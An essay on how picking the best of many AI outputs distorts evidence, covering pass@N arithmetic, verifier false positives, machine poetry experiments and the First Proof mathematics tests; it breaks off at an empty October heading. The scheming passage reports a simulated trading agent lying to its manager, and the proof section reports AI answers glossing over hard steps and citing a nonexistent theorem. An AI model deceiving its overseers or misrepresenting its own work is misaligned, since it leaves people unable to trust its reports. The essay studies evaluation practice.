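# Human selection among AI outputs and its limits as oversight

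## What picking the best of many outputs does to the evidence

Generative AI systems can attempt the same task many times, and the output people see or use is often one that somebody picked. For example, a developer might post only its model's best poem, or a programmer might ask for ten versions of a function and keep the one that runs. Selection here means choosing one or a few outputs from a larger set of AI attempts. It changes what the selected output is evidence of, which is easy to overlook because the output looks the same as it would if the system had produced it on the first try.

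Selection matters for AI safety because some people also propose it as a means of control. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot easily judge unaided, and one hope is that a person who could not write a good answer can still recognise one. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a good answer and how hard it is to recognise one, and researchers dispute how wide it is. Human pickers also have weaknesses such as habituation, a decline in scrutiny after repeated exposure to similar items. But some effects of selection follow from arithmetic alone and hold for any picker, human or machine.

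### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. The model uses the text so far to score every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder typically draws the next token at random according to them. The new token joins the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^94 possible 20-token continuations, so two runs that differ in one early word can produce very different texts.

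The differences grow in an agent, a system that uses a model to plan, call software tools and act on the results. Given the same complaint, one run of a customer-support agent may ask a clarifying question while another goes straight to a human colleague. Fixing the random draw does not remove all of this variation, because the mix of requests a server handles together can slightly change the model's numerical results, and databases and web pages change between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times on 15 models, with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero wherever a model allowed it. Even so, agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another.

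So a prompt corresponds to a whole distribution of possible outputs, and each attempt is a draw from it.

### Display, improvement and filtering

One reason people pick from that distribution is to show a system off. This becomes cherry-picking when they don't say how many attempts there were or how they chose among them. The audience then lacks the denominator, the number of attempts or problems from which the reported successes came. Research papers have a milder form of this fault. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that scores for agents too often come from a single run, and that papers too rarely say how many runs they used.

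People also pick from many outputs simply to get a better result. Best-of-N means drawing N outputs and keeping the one that a person or program scores highest. Someone who generates 20 logos to get one good one has little reason to mind if the other 19 are bad, apart from the cost of making them and the time spent looking. When a program does the scoring, it usually has to use a proxy score, which is a measurable substitute for the quality one cares about. This score often comes from a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score outputs.

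Selection can also keep bad results out, as when the maintainer of a software project rejects faulty code. A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects an output, whether a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another model. A false positive is a wrong or harmful output that the verifier accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes verification from ranking. A verifier judges each candidate alone against a standard and can reject them all, whereas a ranker picks the best of several candidates even if all of them are bad.

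### The arithmetic of trying many times

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. This is pass@1. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is pass@N (many papers write pass@k). If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a system succeeds on 5 percent of attempts (p = 0.05), someone who asks it 20 times (N = 20) has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one success, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99 percent.

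Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators estimate pass@N from a batch of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the standard method to Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Evaluators run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of N attempts that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The method assumes that each attempt is an independent draw.

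The simple formula can give the wrong answer when applied to a system's average success rate over a set of problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids this by deriving the formula for a single problem and only then averaging over problems. Suppose a system averages 5 percent over 100 problems. If it has a 5 percent chance on each, 20 attempts per problem should solve about 64 of them. If it always solves five and never solves the other 95, it will solve only five whether it gets 20 attempts per problem or 20,000.

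Real systems fall somewhere between. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had models attempt each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times. The tasks were things like changing a booking or processing a refund. The researchers reset the database before each attempt, and a program then checked whether the attempt had left the records in the right state. Four of their models, by success on a single attempt and by the number of tasks solved at least once and every time:

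| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

From Kimi-K3's average, the formula would predict that it solves nearly every task at least once and almost none every time. Both predictions are off, the second by 68 tasks. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra seems more important. The two models have nearly the same pass@1, but an audience that saw only successes would think Kimi-K3 much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and also stronger than Claude Opus 5. A hotel that needs the booking to be right every time would conclude the opposite. The spread is similar in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 69 percent on a single attempt, 87 percent when at least one of eight attempts must pass, and 44 percent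 when all eight must pass.

The quality of poems and essays is a matter of degree, so it is useful to measure how far the best of N outputs is above the average. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the picker can judge it perfectly. The chance that all N outputs fall below some level x is the chance that one does, raised to the power N. This gives the distribution of the best output's quality, and the mean of that distribution is the expected best. It is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for N = 10, about 2.5 for N = 100, and about 3.2 for N = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of outputs therefore raises the expected best by less than the one before.

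These figures make showcases hard to compare. If two systems have the same spread of quality but one is a full standard deviation better on average, the best of 100 outputs from the weaker system will look about as good as the best of ten from the stronger one, at roughly 2.5 standard deviations above the weaker system's mean. Picking also favours erratic systems. If one system has the same average as another but twice the spread, its best of ten will be twice as far above the mean. All this assumes that the picker sees true quality. A picker who relies on a noisy score gains less and tends to overrate the winner, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

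### How good the accepted outputs are

When selection serves as a filter, the figure to know is accepted-output accuracy, the share of accepted outputs that are in fact good. It depends on three quantities. Let b be the base rate, the share of good outputs before any filtering. Let s be the share of good outputs that the verifier accepts, so that 1 − s is its rate of wrongly rejecting good work. Let f be the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Accepted good outputs then make up bs of the total and accepted bad ones (1 − b)f, which gives

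accepted-output accuracy = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

A verifier that accepts 90 percent of good outputs and 10 percent of bad ones will still accept more bad outputs than good ones if only 5 percent of the outputs are good. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would accept 45 of the 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so only about 32 percent of the 140 accepted outputs would be good.

If half the outputs were good to begin with, 90 percent of those the same verifier accepted would be good, compared with 32 percent when only 5 percent are good to begin with. When good outputs are this rare, wrongly accepting bad ones matters much more than wrongly rejecting good ones: accepting every good output would raise the accuracy only from 32 to 34 percent, while cutting the false positive rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 83 percent. Drawing more attempts from the same system doesn't change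 the proportion of good outputs, which is why resampling against a fallible test can raise accuracy only up to a limit.

Real false positive rates can be much higher than 10 percent. Li and colleagues examined 121,680 recorded runs, of which 79,853 had failed, and measured how many of the failures would have passed superficial checks. The strictest of these checks required the agent to finish cleanly, make at least one change to the records, and not end on an explicit tool error. It accepted 67 percent of the failures. The loosest required only a clean finish and accepted 85 percent. Even if the strictest check accepted every successful run, by the formula at most 44 percent of the runs it accepted would be successes, a small improvement on the roughly 34 percent of all runs that succeeded.

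### Existence claims and rate claims

Someone who says "This proof is correct" is making an existence claim, which means claiming that a certain kind of thing exists and presenting an example. Selection doesn't weaken such a claim as long as the check is sound, so it doesn't matter whether the proof was the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. Mathematics has verifiers that come close to this ideal, such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false positives, but they class unit tests (small programs that try out a piece of code) and AI judges as fallible.

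If a reviewer makes mistakes, selection can undermine even the claim that a system can produce a correct answer at least once. Suppose a system never answers some question correctly, and a reviewer wrongly accepts one answer in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that the reviewer has accepted at least one wrong answer, and someone shown only that answer could conclude that the system had succeeded.

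"The system proves such things" is a claim about how often the system succeeds, so evaluating it requires knowing the number of attempts. Suppose one system solves a problem half the time and another solves it once in 100 attempts. A success on a single, unselected attempt is 50 times as probable from the first system as from the second, so it is strong evidence for the first. At least one success in 1,000 attempts is almost certain from either system, so it is almost no evidence for one over the other. An audience that does not know whether there was one attempt or 1,000 cannot tell how far to revise its opinion.

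People revise their opinions anyway, and *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how. The researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that did, then trained a small language model to predict when a belief would shift. The predicted chance of a shift averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. If that is correct, a showcase of a model's best outputs leaves out the wrong answers, from which people learn most.

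The researchers then compared the predicted beliefs with the real performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model at better than even odds, but worst for a user who demanded 99 percent confidence, though the eight scores at that threshold were close together (0.379 for GPT-4, 0.392 for the best). The researchers take this to mean that larger models can induce false confidence. In one of their examples, Llama-2 70B worked out a quantity in economics and then failed at basic arithmetic, which few people would expect of a human economist.

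One explanation, from Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), is that people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success had no relation to how many people got a problem wrong. Participants expected a strong relation, and a success on a problem that humans find hard raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one. Experience did not fully correct this. In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw each result. People did better on one type of problem and the AI on the other, so the right policy was to split the work. At the end, 34 percent still gave everything to the AI when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15 percent when it was presented as a black box. The groups were small (just under 60 people each), and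 both papers used models that are now several generations old. People's tendency to reason this way probably changes more slowly than the models do, but neither paper can show that. If it has persisted, showing people hand-picked successes on hard problems will push them towards a mistake they were already inclined to make.

### Harmless samples and harmful rates

A harmless output picked from many shows only that the system can produce harmless outputs, which nobody doubts. It is very weak evidence that the system is safe, because safety depends on how often the outputs are harmful or how bad the worst ones are. If nine in ten of a system's outputs are harmful, someone who draws 20 still has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one harmless output to show. Viewers may also infer more from that output than it supports. In the experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*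 (2025), people predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were much closer to what humans chose than to what the model chose.

Selection can also make AI behaviour look more alarming than it is. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers did not intend. They found that much of the discussion relied on striking transcripts, and they compared it with the ape-language research of the 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee taught to sign, became famous for signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. The excitement collapsed only after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. One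 of the AI studies under review presented its single example, a simulated stock trader that lied to its manager, as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers who present such examples to report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

One real transcript of a system doing something dangerous, if nobody coached it, establishes that the system is capable of that behavior, but no single transcript can establish that it is incapable. If the potential harm is severe enough, knowing that the system is capable of it may be all a decision-maker needs.

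Unselected samples are better evidence of safety, but they can still miss rare harms. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a run of attempts with no success does not show that the true chance of success is zero. The same is true of harm. If 20 random outputs are all harmless, the harmful rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 outputs has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, while a million uses will produce about 100 harmful outputs. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a system that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent.

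Some researchers estimate the small probability of a harmful output instead of waiting for one to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the chance that each test query draws out a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of those chances to deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does something similar with 309 queries, each in 25 paraphrases. Estimates from 30 percent of these 7,725 prompts reliably forecast how bad the worst of the remaining prompts would be. The 2025 forecasts allow for more queries but not for different kinds of queries, so they depend on future users asking roughly what past users asked.

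## Machine poems chosen by people and at random

Poetry is convenient for measuring how people's opinion of an AI system changes when a person picks which outputs they see. A language model can write a dozen poems in seconds, and readers need no training to say which ones they like or whether they think a person wrote them. Researchers began doing this around 2020, when companies and newspapers were already showing the public hand-picked machine writing.

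### The unicorns and the robot's essay

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the language model GPT-2 with a set of sample texts. One sample, labelled "machine-written, 10 tries", continued a news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI said that a good sample took a few tries, and that on familiar topics such as Brexit the model wrote something reasonable about half the time. Ten tries is a lot at that rate, so either the unicorn story was harder for the model or the staff wanted something much better than reasonable.

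OpenAI's staff chose by hand which samples to show, which the company acknowledged in a footnote as "some meta-cherry-picking". Readers knew how many tries the unicorn story had taken, but not how many other prompts OpenAI had tried. Three months later the company released about 250,000 outputs for each version and setting of the model, which let anyone see what GPT-2 typically wrote.

The *Guardian* also disclosed its number of attempts, but it edited the outputs as well as selecting from them. On 8 September 2020 it ran an essay by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, under a headline saying that a robot had written the "entire article". The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed readers to the editor's note underneath. According to the note, GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and the newspaper had edited together the best parts of each.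 The *Guardian* did not publish the eight originals or its edits with the piece. Laura Smith reported in *California Magazine* that Liam Porr, the student who ran the model, later said all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim".

The editor who commissioned the essay defended the method in an interview, *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020). She said that the newspaper edits human writers in the same way, and that the piece was representative of GPT-3's best outputs. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-3 can write such a piece, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what GPT-3 usually writes.

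Combining the best parts of several versions of an essay can also improve it much more than picking the best whole version. Suppose an essay has nine paragraphs whose quality varies independently, and the essay is as good as their average. Good and bad paragraphs partly cancel out, so whole essays vary only a third as much as single paragraphs. Choosing the best of eight versions of each paragraph therefore improves the essay three times as much as choosing the best of eight essays. Real paragraphs depend on one another, so the true advantage is probably smaller, but a reader who knows only that there were eight attempts will still tend to underestimate how much selection took place.

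### Two ways of choosing from the same outputs

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, directly compared machine poems picked by people with ones picked at random. In their first experiment, they picked all the machine poems themselves. Thirty people wrote short poems from two given opening lines, and a mid-sized version of GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on the work of professional poets, continued the same lines. The researchers showed 192 judges ten pairs of poems, each with one human and one machine poem, and the judges preferred the human poem 57 percent of the time. Their choices also determined a payment. For one of the ten pairs, €2 went to the writer of the winning poem, or to a randomly chosen other person if the machine won.

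The half of the judges who did not know which poem was which also tried to identify the human one. They could earn €0.50 for getting a randomly chosen pair right. They were right 50.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But amateurs had written the human poems in about ten minutes, and it was unclear how much of GPT-2's success came from the selection of its poems.

The second experiment dealt with both problems. The human poems were now by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. The largest version of GPT-2 received the first two lines of each poem and produced several continuations. One group of judges saw the continuation that the two researchers had voted best, and the other group saw one drawn at random from the same outputs. In each of ten pairs, 384 people said which poem they liked more, and a separate group of 185 tried to spot the human poem, again for €0.50.

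| Average number of pairs out of ten | Machine poems picked by the researchers | Machine poems drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Judge identified the human poem | 5.37 | 6.55 |
| Judge preferred the human poem | 6.23 | 6.69 |

Guessing would give five correct identifications. Picking therefore cut the judges' advantage over guessing by about three quarters, from 1.55 pairs to 0.37. The two groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as a medium-sized effect. Picking did less to make people like the machine poems than to hide where they came from. Its effect on liking was less than half as large, at about 0.28 standard deviations going by the averages and spreads in the paper, and the professional poets still won 62 percent of the time against hand-picked machine poems.

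Later papers describe this result in ways that are hard to reconcile. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, write that how the poems were chosen made only a small difference to quality ratings and detection. That is fair for liking but not for detection. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, cite the experiments as evidence that tests of this kind no longer separate humans from machines, but don't mention that judges did tell them apart when the machine poems were chosen at random. The original paper is easy to misread this way. According to its subtitle, people "cannot differentiate" AI poetry from human poetry, which is true only for the poems picked by people. One sentence in its results section also swaps the two groups by mistake.

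Saying that people "cannot" detect the machine poems is too strong, even for the picked ones. The judges' score of 5.37 was just short of being significantly different from the five expected by guessing (p = 0.07), and the data are compatible with a true success rate from 50 to about 58 percent. There is much stronger evidence that picking made detection harder than that it made detection impossible.

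Köbis and Mossink do not report in the paper how many outputs they chose from each time, so nobody can work out how much a further round of selection would have added. They also chose the outputs themselves, after predicting that selection would make detection harder. They suggested that later experiments let other participants choose.

### Haiku that three laypeople liked

Jimpei Hitsuwari and colleagues at Kyoto University ran an experiment with independent pickers. They took haiku, the short Japanese form, from a program built at Hokkaido University. According to the university's Japanese release, *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022), three people who took no other part in the study rated machine haiku, and the researchers used 20 that these raters had scored highly. They drew another 20 at random from the program's output. The human haiku came from a saijiki, a reference book of seasonal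 words with example poems. (The Japanese release gives 20 human haiku and the English one gives 40.)

The 385 participants rated the machine haiku picked by people as the most beautiful. They rated the randomly selected machine haiku about as highly as the human ones, and they could not tell which haiku were human. Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022) presents this as a success for collaboration between humans and AI, although the three pickers only chose among the machine's haiku and didn't write or edit any.

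This differs from the GPT-2 result, where people could tell that randomly chosen poems were machine-written, and selection mostly made the poems harder to detect. Randomly chosen haiku already passed as human, but selection still affected how beautiful people found them. The form may explain why the random haiku did so well. A haiku has very few words, and the researchers had expected readers to fill in the image themselves, which leaves a machine fewer chances to go wrong.

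The size of the benefit is unclear because Kyoto University does not report how large the difference in beauty was or how many haiku the raters read. The pickers were amateurs, like most of the participants, so the two groups probably had similar taste. The researchers warn that expert poets might judge quite differently. The human haiku had also been selected, since editors choose what goes into a saijiki. A random machine haiku that matches a published human one has therefore met a higher standard than the average human attempt.

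### Newer models and fewer discards

Marklová and colleagues tested GPT-4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-2, and report no selection among its outputs. They cut off 16 published Czech poems at a natural break, asked the model to write the next stanza, and used what it wrote without changes. They wanted to test the kind of text that people will post online in bulk with little effort. For a given poem, each of 126 readers saw either the machine's stanza or the poet's own, never both. The readers guessed the author correctly 45.8 percent of the time, and on average they rated the machine's stanzas as highly as the human ones or higher. Readers with a literary background did no better at guessing.

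The result shows that a model can pass in this task without anyone choosing its best work. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 could write a whole Czech poem that passes, because these readers saw only one stanza at a time, following the start of a human-written poem. Marklová and colleagues expect that picking, editing and better prompts would improve the poems substantially, but they did not test this.

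Tohar and colleagues spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry by giving it principles, criticising its drafts and asking for revisions. They then had it generate 30 poems and kept 20, dropping the others to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics. They lost two more to recording problems. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of the remaining 18 poems and three by established poets. They identified GPT-4's poems as human 52 percent of the time and the poets' poems 54 percent of the time. With so few readers, the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 points in GPT-4's favour to 18 points in the poets' favour.

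Keeping 20 of 30 poems is mild selection. Even keeping the 20 best would have raised the average quality by only about half a standard deviation, compared with 1.5 for keeping the single best of ten. The seven months of coaching probably mattered much more. Prompts alone can also change the result. In an experiment by Deni Béchard, readers more often mistook GPT-4's poems for human work when the model had worked under many constraints than when it had worked under few. A description of a model's typical output therefore means little without knowing what people asked for and how much they helped.

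### Whether picking still matters when typical poems pass

Neither of these newer experiments compared picked and random poems from the same model, so neither measures the effect of picking as Köbis and Mossink did. Comparing the two experiments with each other doesn't help much, since they differ in language, model, prompts and readers. The haiku study is the closest to a direct test, and it suggests that picking still raises people's opinion of the work when they can no longer tell who wrote it.

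Human selection might also make machine work seem more human. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty is human*, analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. People called their favourite picture human-made about 77 percent of the time, while others called the same pictures human-made about 55 percent of the time. This held for AI pictures too. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery on poems by GPT-3.5 and by well-known poets. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale.

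If liking a poem leads readers to think a person wrote it, someone who picks the most likeable poems will also tend to pick those that most often pass as human, which could push readers' accuracy below 50 percent. But readers may also enjoy a poem more because they already believe a person wrote it, and Chen and colleagues' data can't fully separate these explanations. Their estimate also compares readers' reactions to the same poem, so it cannot directly predict what happens when someone replaces a weak poem with a better one.

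Selection can hide a digital poet's other weaknesses even when readers can't tell that a machine wrote the poems. By removing near-duplicates, Tohar and colleagues removed evidence of how often their model repeated itself. A reader would hardly notice the repetition in three poems but would notice it in a whole book. They also report that they failed to teach the model consistent rhyme and metre. The prompt for the test poems required neither, so the 52 percent figure tells us little about the formal verse that the model could not write. Readers need to know what kinds of poem were attempted as well as how many, and Tohar and colleagues deserve credit for reporting both.

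### Forgers, bots and harm

Whether picked or random poems are better evidence depends on how someone will use the model. Köbis and Mossink compare their picked poems to the work of a person who uses GPT-2 as a writing aid, and their random poems to the output of an unsupervised Twitter bot. Somebody who wants to pass off machine text as their own can throw away the bad drafts, so the picked poems give a more realistic estimate in that case. The same goes for fake news and impersonation, which were among OpenAI's reasons for withholding the full GPT-2 in 2019. A showcase of the best samples is a fair warning of what a patient forger could produce if it includes the number of tries, which determines how much work the forgery takes.

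The experiments provide very little evidence about the harm a system might do when no person selects its outputs. Readers judged who had written a poem and how good it was, and nobody asked them to look for false or dangerous content. Even the Czech stanzas that no person selected are far too few, at 16, to rule out rare harms. A larger sample would be evidence only about requests for stanzas, which give a model little opportunity to do harm.

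## Mathematical proofs: hand-picked attempts and refereed attempts

Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it, but selection still matters to anyone who wants to know how often a system gets proofs right, or who has to find the correct proof among several that look alike. First Proof, a series of tests run by research mathematicians, tightened its controls on selection twice in 2026. In February, participants could choose among their systems' attempts. In June the organisers ran the systems themselves, and in October they began to penalise wrong answers.

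### February: a week without enforcement

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had an unpublished proof of at most five pages for each, and they kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try the problems. The rules disallowed mathematical help from people, but the organisers did not enforce the rules or grade the results.

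The organisers had also tried the problems on AI models. According to Scientific American, the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct, so someone who accepted every confident proof would have been right 20 percent of the time. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 already existed.

OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. It says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten proofs (for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) have a high chance of being correct. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after getting expert feedback, and they passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style. For some problems, OpenAI presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".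 It concedes that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

OpenAI published an attempt at every problem, including attempts it did not believe were correct, so readers know how many problems its successes came from. But in this account it does not say how many attempts it made at each problem, which problems involved a choice among several attempts, or what was wrong with those it rejected. The number of attempts matters because selection can greatly raise the success rate. If each attempt at a problem has a 20 percent chance of being right, and the staff can always recognise a correct proof, the best of three attempts will be right 49 percent of the time and the best of five 67 percent. The suggestions to retry fruitful strategies could have raised the rate further by letting people keep the good parts of a failed attempt, much as the *Guardian*'s editors did with GPT-3's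 essays.

The five proofs also came from several versions of the model, which was still in training that week. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, says that it could solve problems 9 and 10 at first and at least three more as training went on, with problem 4 coming two days after problem 6. OpenAI does not say whether the last version could have produced all five. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 had results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, but the company was less forthcoming about the number of attempts.

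The human judgment was also fallible. OpenAI at first believed that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The proof was a false positive that people outside the company had to catch. Six proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, though one error in six is not a bad record for judging research mathematics in a few days. OpenAI called the other five proofs only likely to be correct, so they may also contain errors.

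Other participants also submitted attempts. An article from the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that, together, the attempts solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet and it could be hard to tell how much of the work mathematicians had done. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt points out that the systems also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Nobody counted the failures, so the success rate per attempt is unknown.

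### June: four systems, 39 submissions

The organisers ran the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system received ten new problems and had to return its answers within 24 hours, with no further human input. The organisers started each run on a fresh rented machine and later published the logs. They accepted only systems that used publicly available models, which excluded the kind of in-house model that OpenAI had used in February.

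Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The others were harnesses, which are programs that split a problem into steps, check the work and call one or more models many times. A harness could in principle write several proofs and discard most of them before submitting one, and the organisers set no limit on how much text it generated. The new rules therefore barred people from selecting among proofs but let programs do so during the run.

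This made 39 submissions rather than 40, because errors on OpenAI's servers left one harness, ProofCouncil, without an answer to problem 6. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard to grade them. Two or three referees read each submission, which was labeled with an animal name to hide which system had written it. They could rate it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection, and an editorial board combined their reports into one verdict. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Referees counted an error as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

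Abouzaid and colleagues report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. The verdicts on the individual submissions give a less flattering picture:

| System | Main model | Passed | Submitted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and others) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 10 | $117 |
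| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 10 | $1,014 |

No single system solved seven problems. The figure of seven counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems' answers passed expert grading, so it is a best-of-N result with N = 4 and experts making the selection. A mathematician who wanted those seven proofs would have had to pay about $9,100 to run all four systems and then work out which answers to keep. Only 17 of the 39 submissions (44 percent) passed, and even on the seven problems that some system solved, 10 of the 27 submissions failed.

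Problem 5, on the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed equation, shows what picking a proof would involve. ProofCouncil's proof was essentially flawless and took a different approach from the human one. Moonshot and Momus submitted openly incomplete work, which a reader could have set aside quickly. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof but misquoted a known result at exactly the difficult step, and the organisers say that a non-expert would struggle to find the error. Anyone choosing between the two apparently complete proofs would therefore have needed to know the field well.

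Pooling also added less than the separate scores might suggest. If the four systems had succeeded independently, each at its own overall rate on every problem, together they should have solved about nine of the ten problems. They solved seven because they tended to fail on the same ones. Three of the four relied mainly on the same model, and Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the same five problems, although Moonshot cost 41 times as much.

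Reports of the batch differ on how well the best system did. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives it "six or seven" out of ten. Referees passed six of ProofCouncil's answers, but the organisers think it plausible that it would also have solved problem 6, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. Momus's score of one pass may also be too low, because its developers found signs that technical faults had corrupted its run. The pooled figure of seven needs no such qualifications, which may be one reason people repeat it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a paper that tests models on randomly sampled conjectures, lists the pooled figure first among three noteworthy findings from the batch and does not include any individual system's score.

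The separate scores also have limits. A single run on each problem gives a fair estimate of a system's pass@1, but with only ten problems the estimate is very rough. A system that passes on six could have a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The organisers also selected the problems. They first tried the candidates on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and these models solved none of the ten that went into the test. The organisers dropped two candidates after the trials because the answer followed quickly from published work. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of similar research questions would be. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, which a mathematician starting on an open question can't count on.

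### Where the proofs were thin

The referees repeatedly found that the AI answers explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 8 covered easy material at length, but for the crucial step it gave only a vague paragraph about standard arguments and some irrelevant citations. Its answer to problem 4 deduced the result from a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

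This pattern makes it hard to select proofs by reading them quickly. A proof with one false step fails however careful the other steps are, so the amount of detail is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Checking a random sample of steps would not help much, because most steps are routine and most routine steps are correct. If one of a proof's 40 steps is wrong, a reader who checks ten at random will miss it three times out of four. An expert can do better by going straight to the hard part, but needs to know where it is. A proof in Lean leaves less room for this fault because the computer checks every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 came with Lean certificates.

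A proof could pass refereeing despite bad writing or citations, because the organisers told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions. All three passing answers to problem 2 closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, without properly crediting him. Referees thought a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a human had submitted it.

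At least five of the 22 failing submissions would have been easy to filter out, because they included a statement that the solution had a gap or was partial. But rejected answers carried no penalty, so there was no benefit to leaving them out.

### October: a penalty for being wrong

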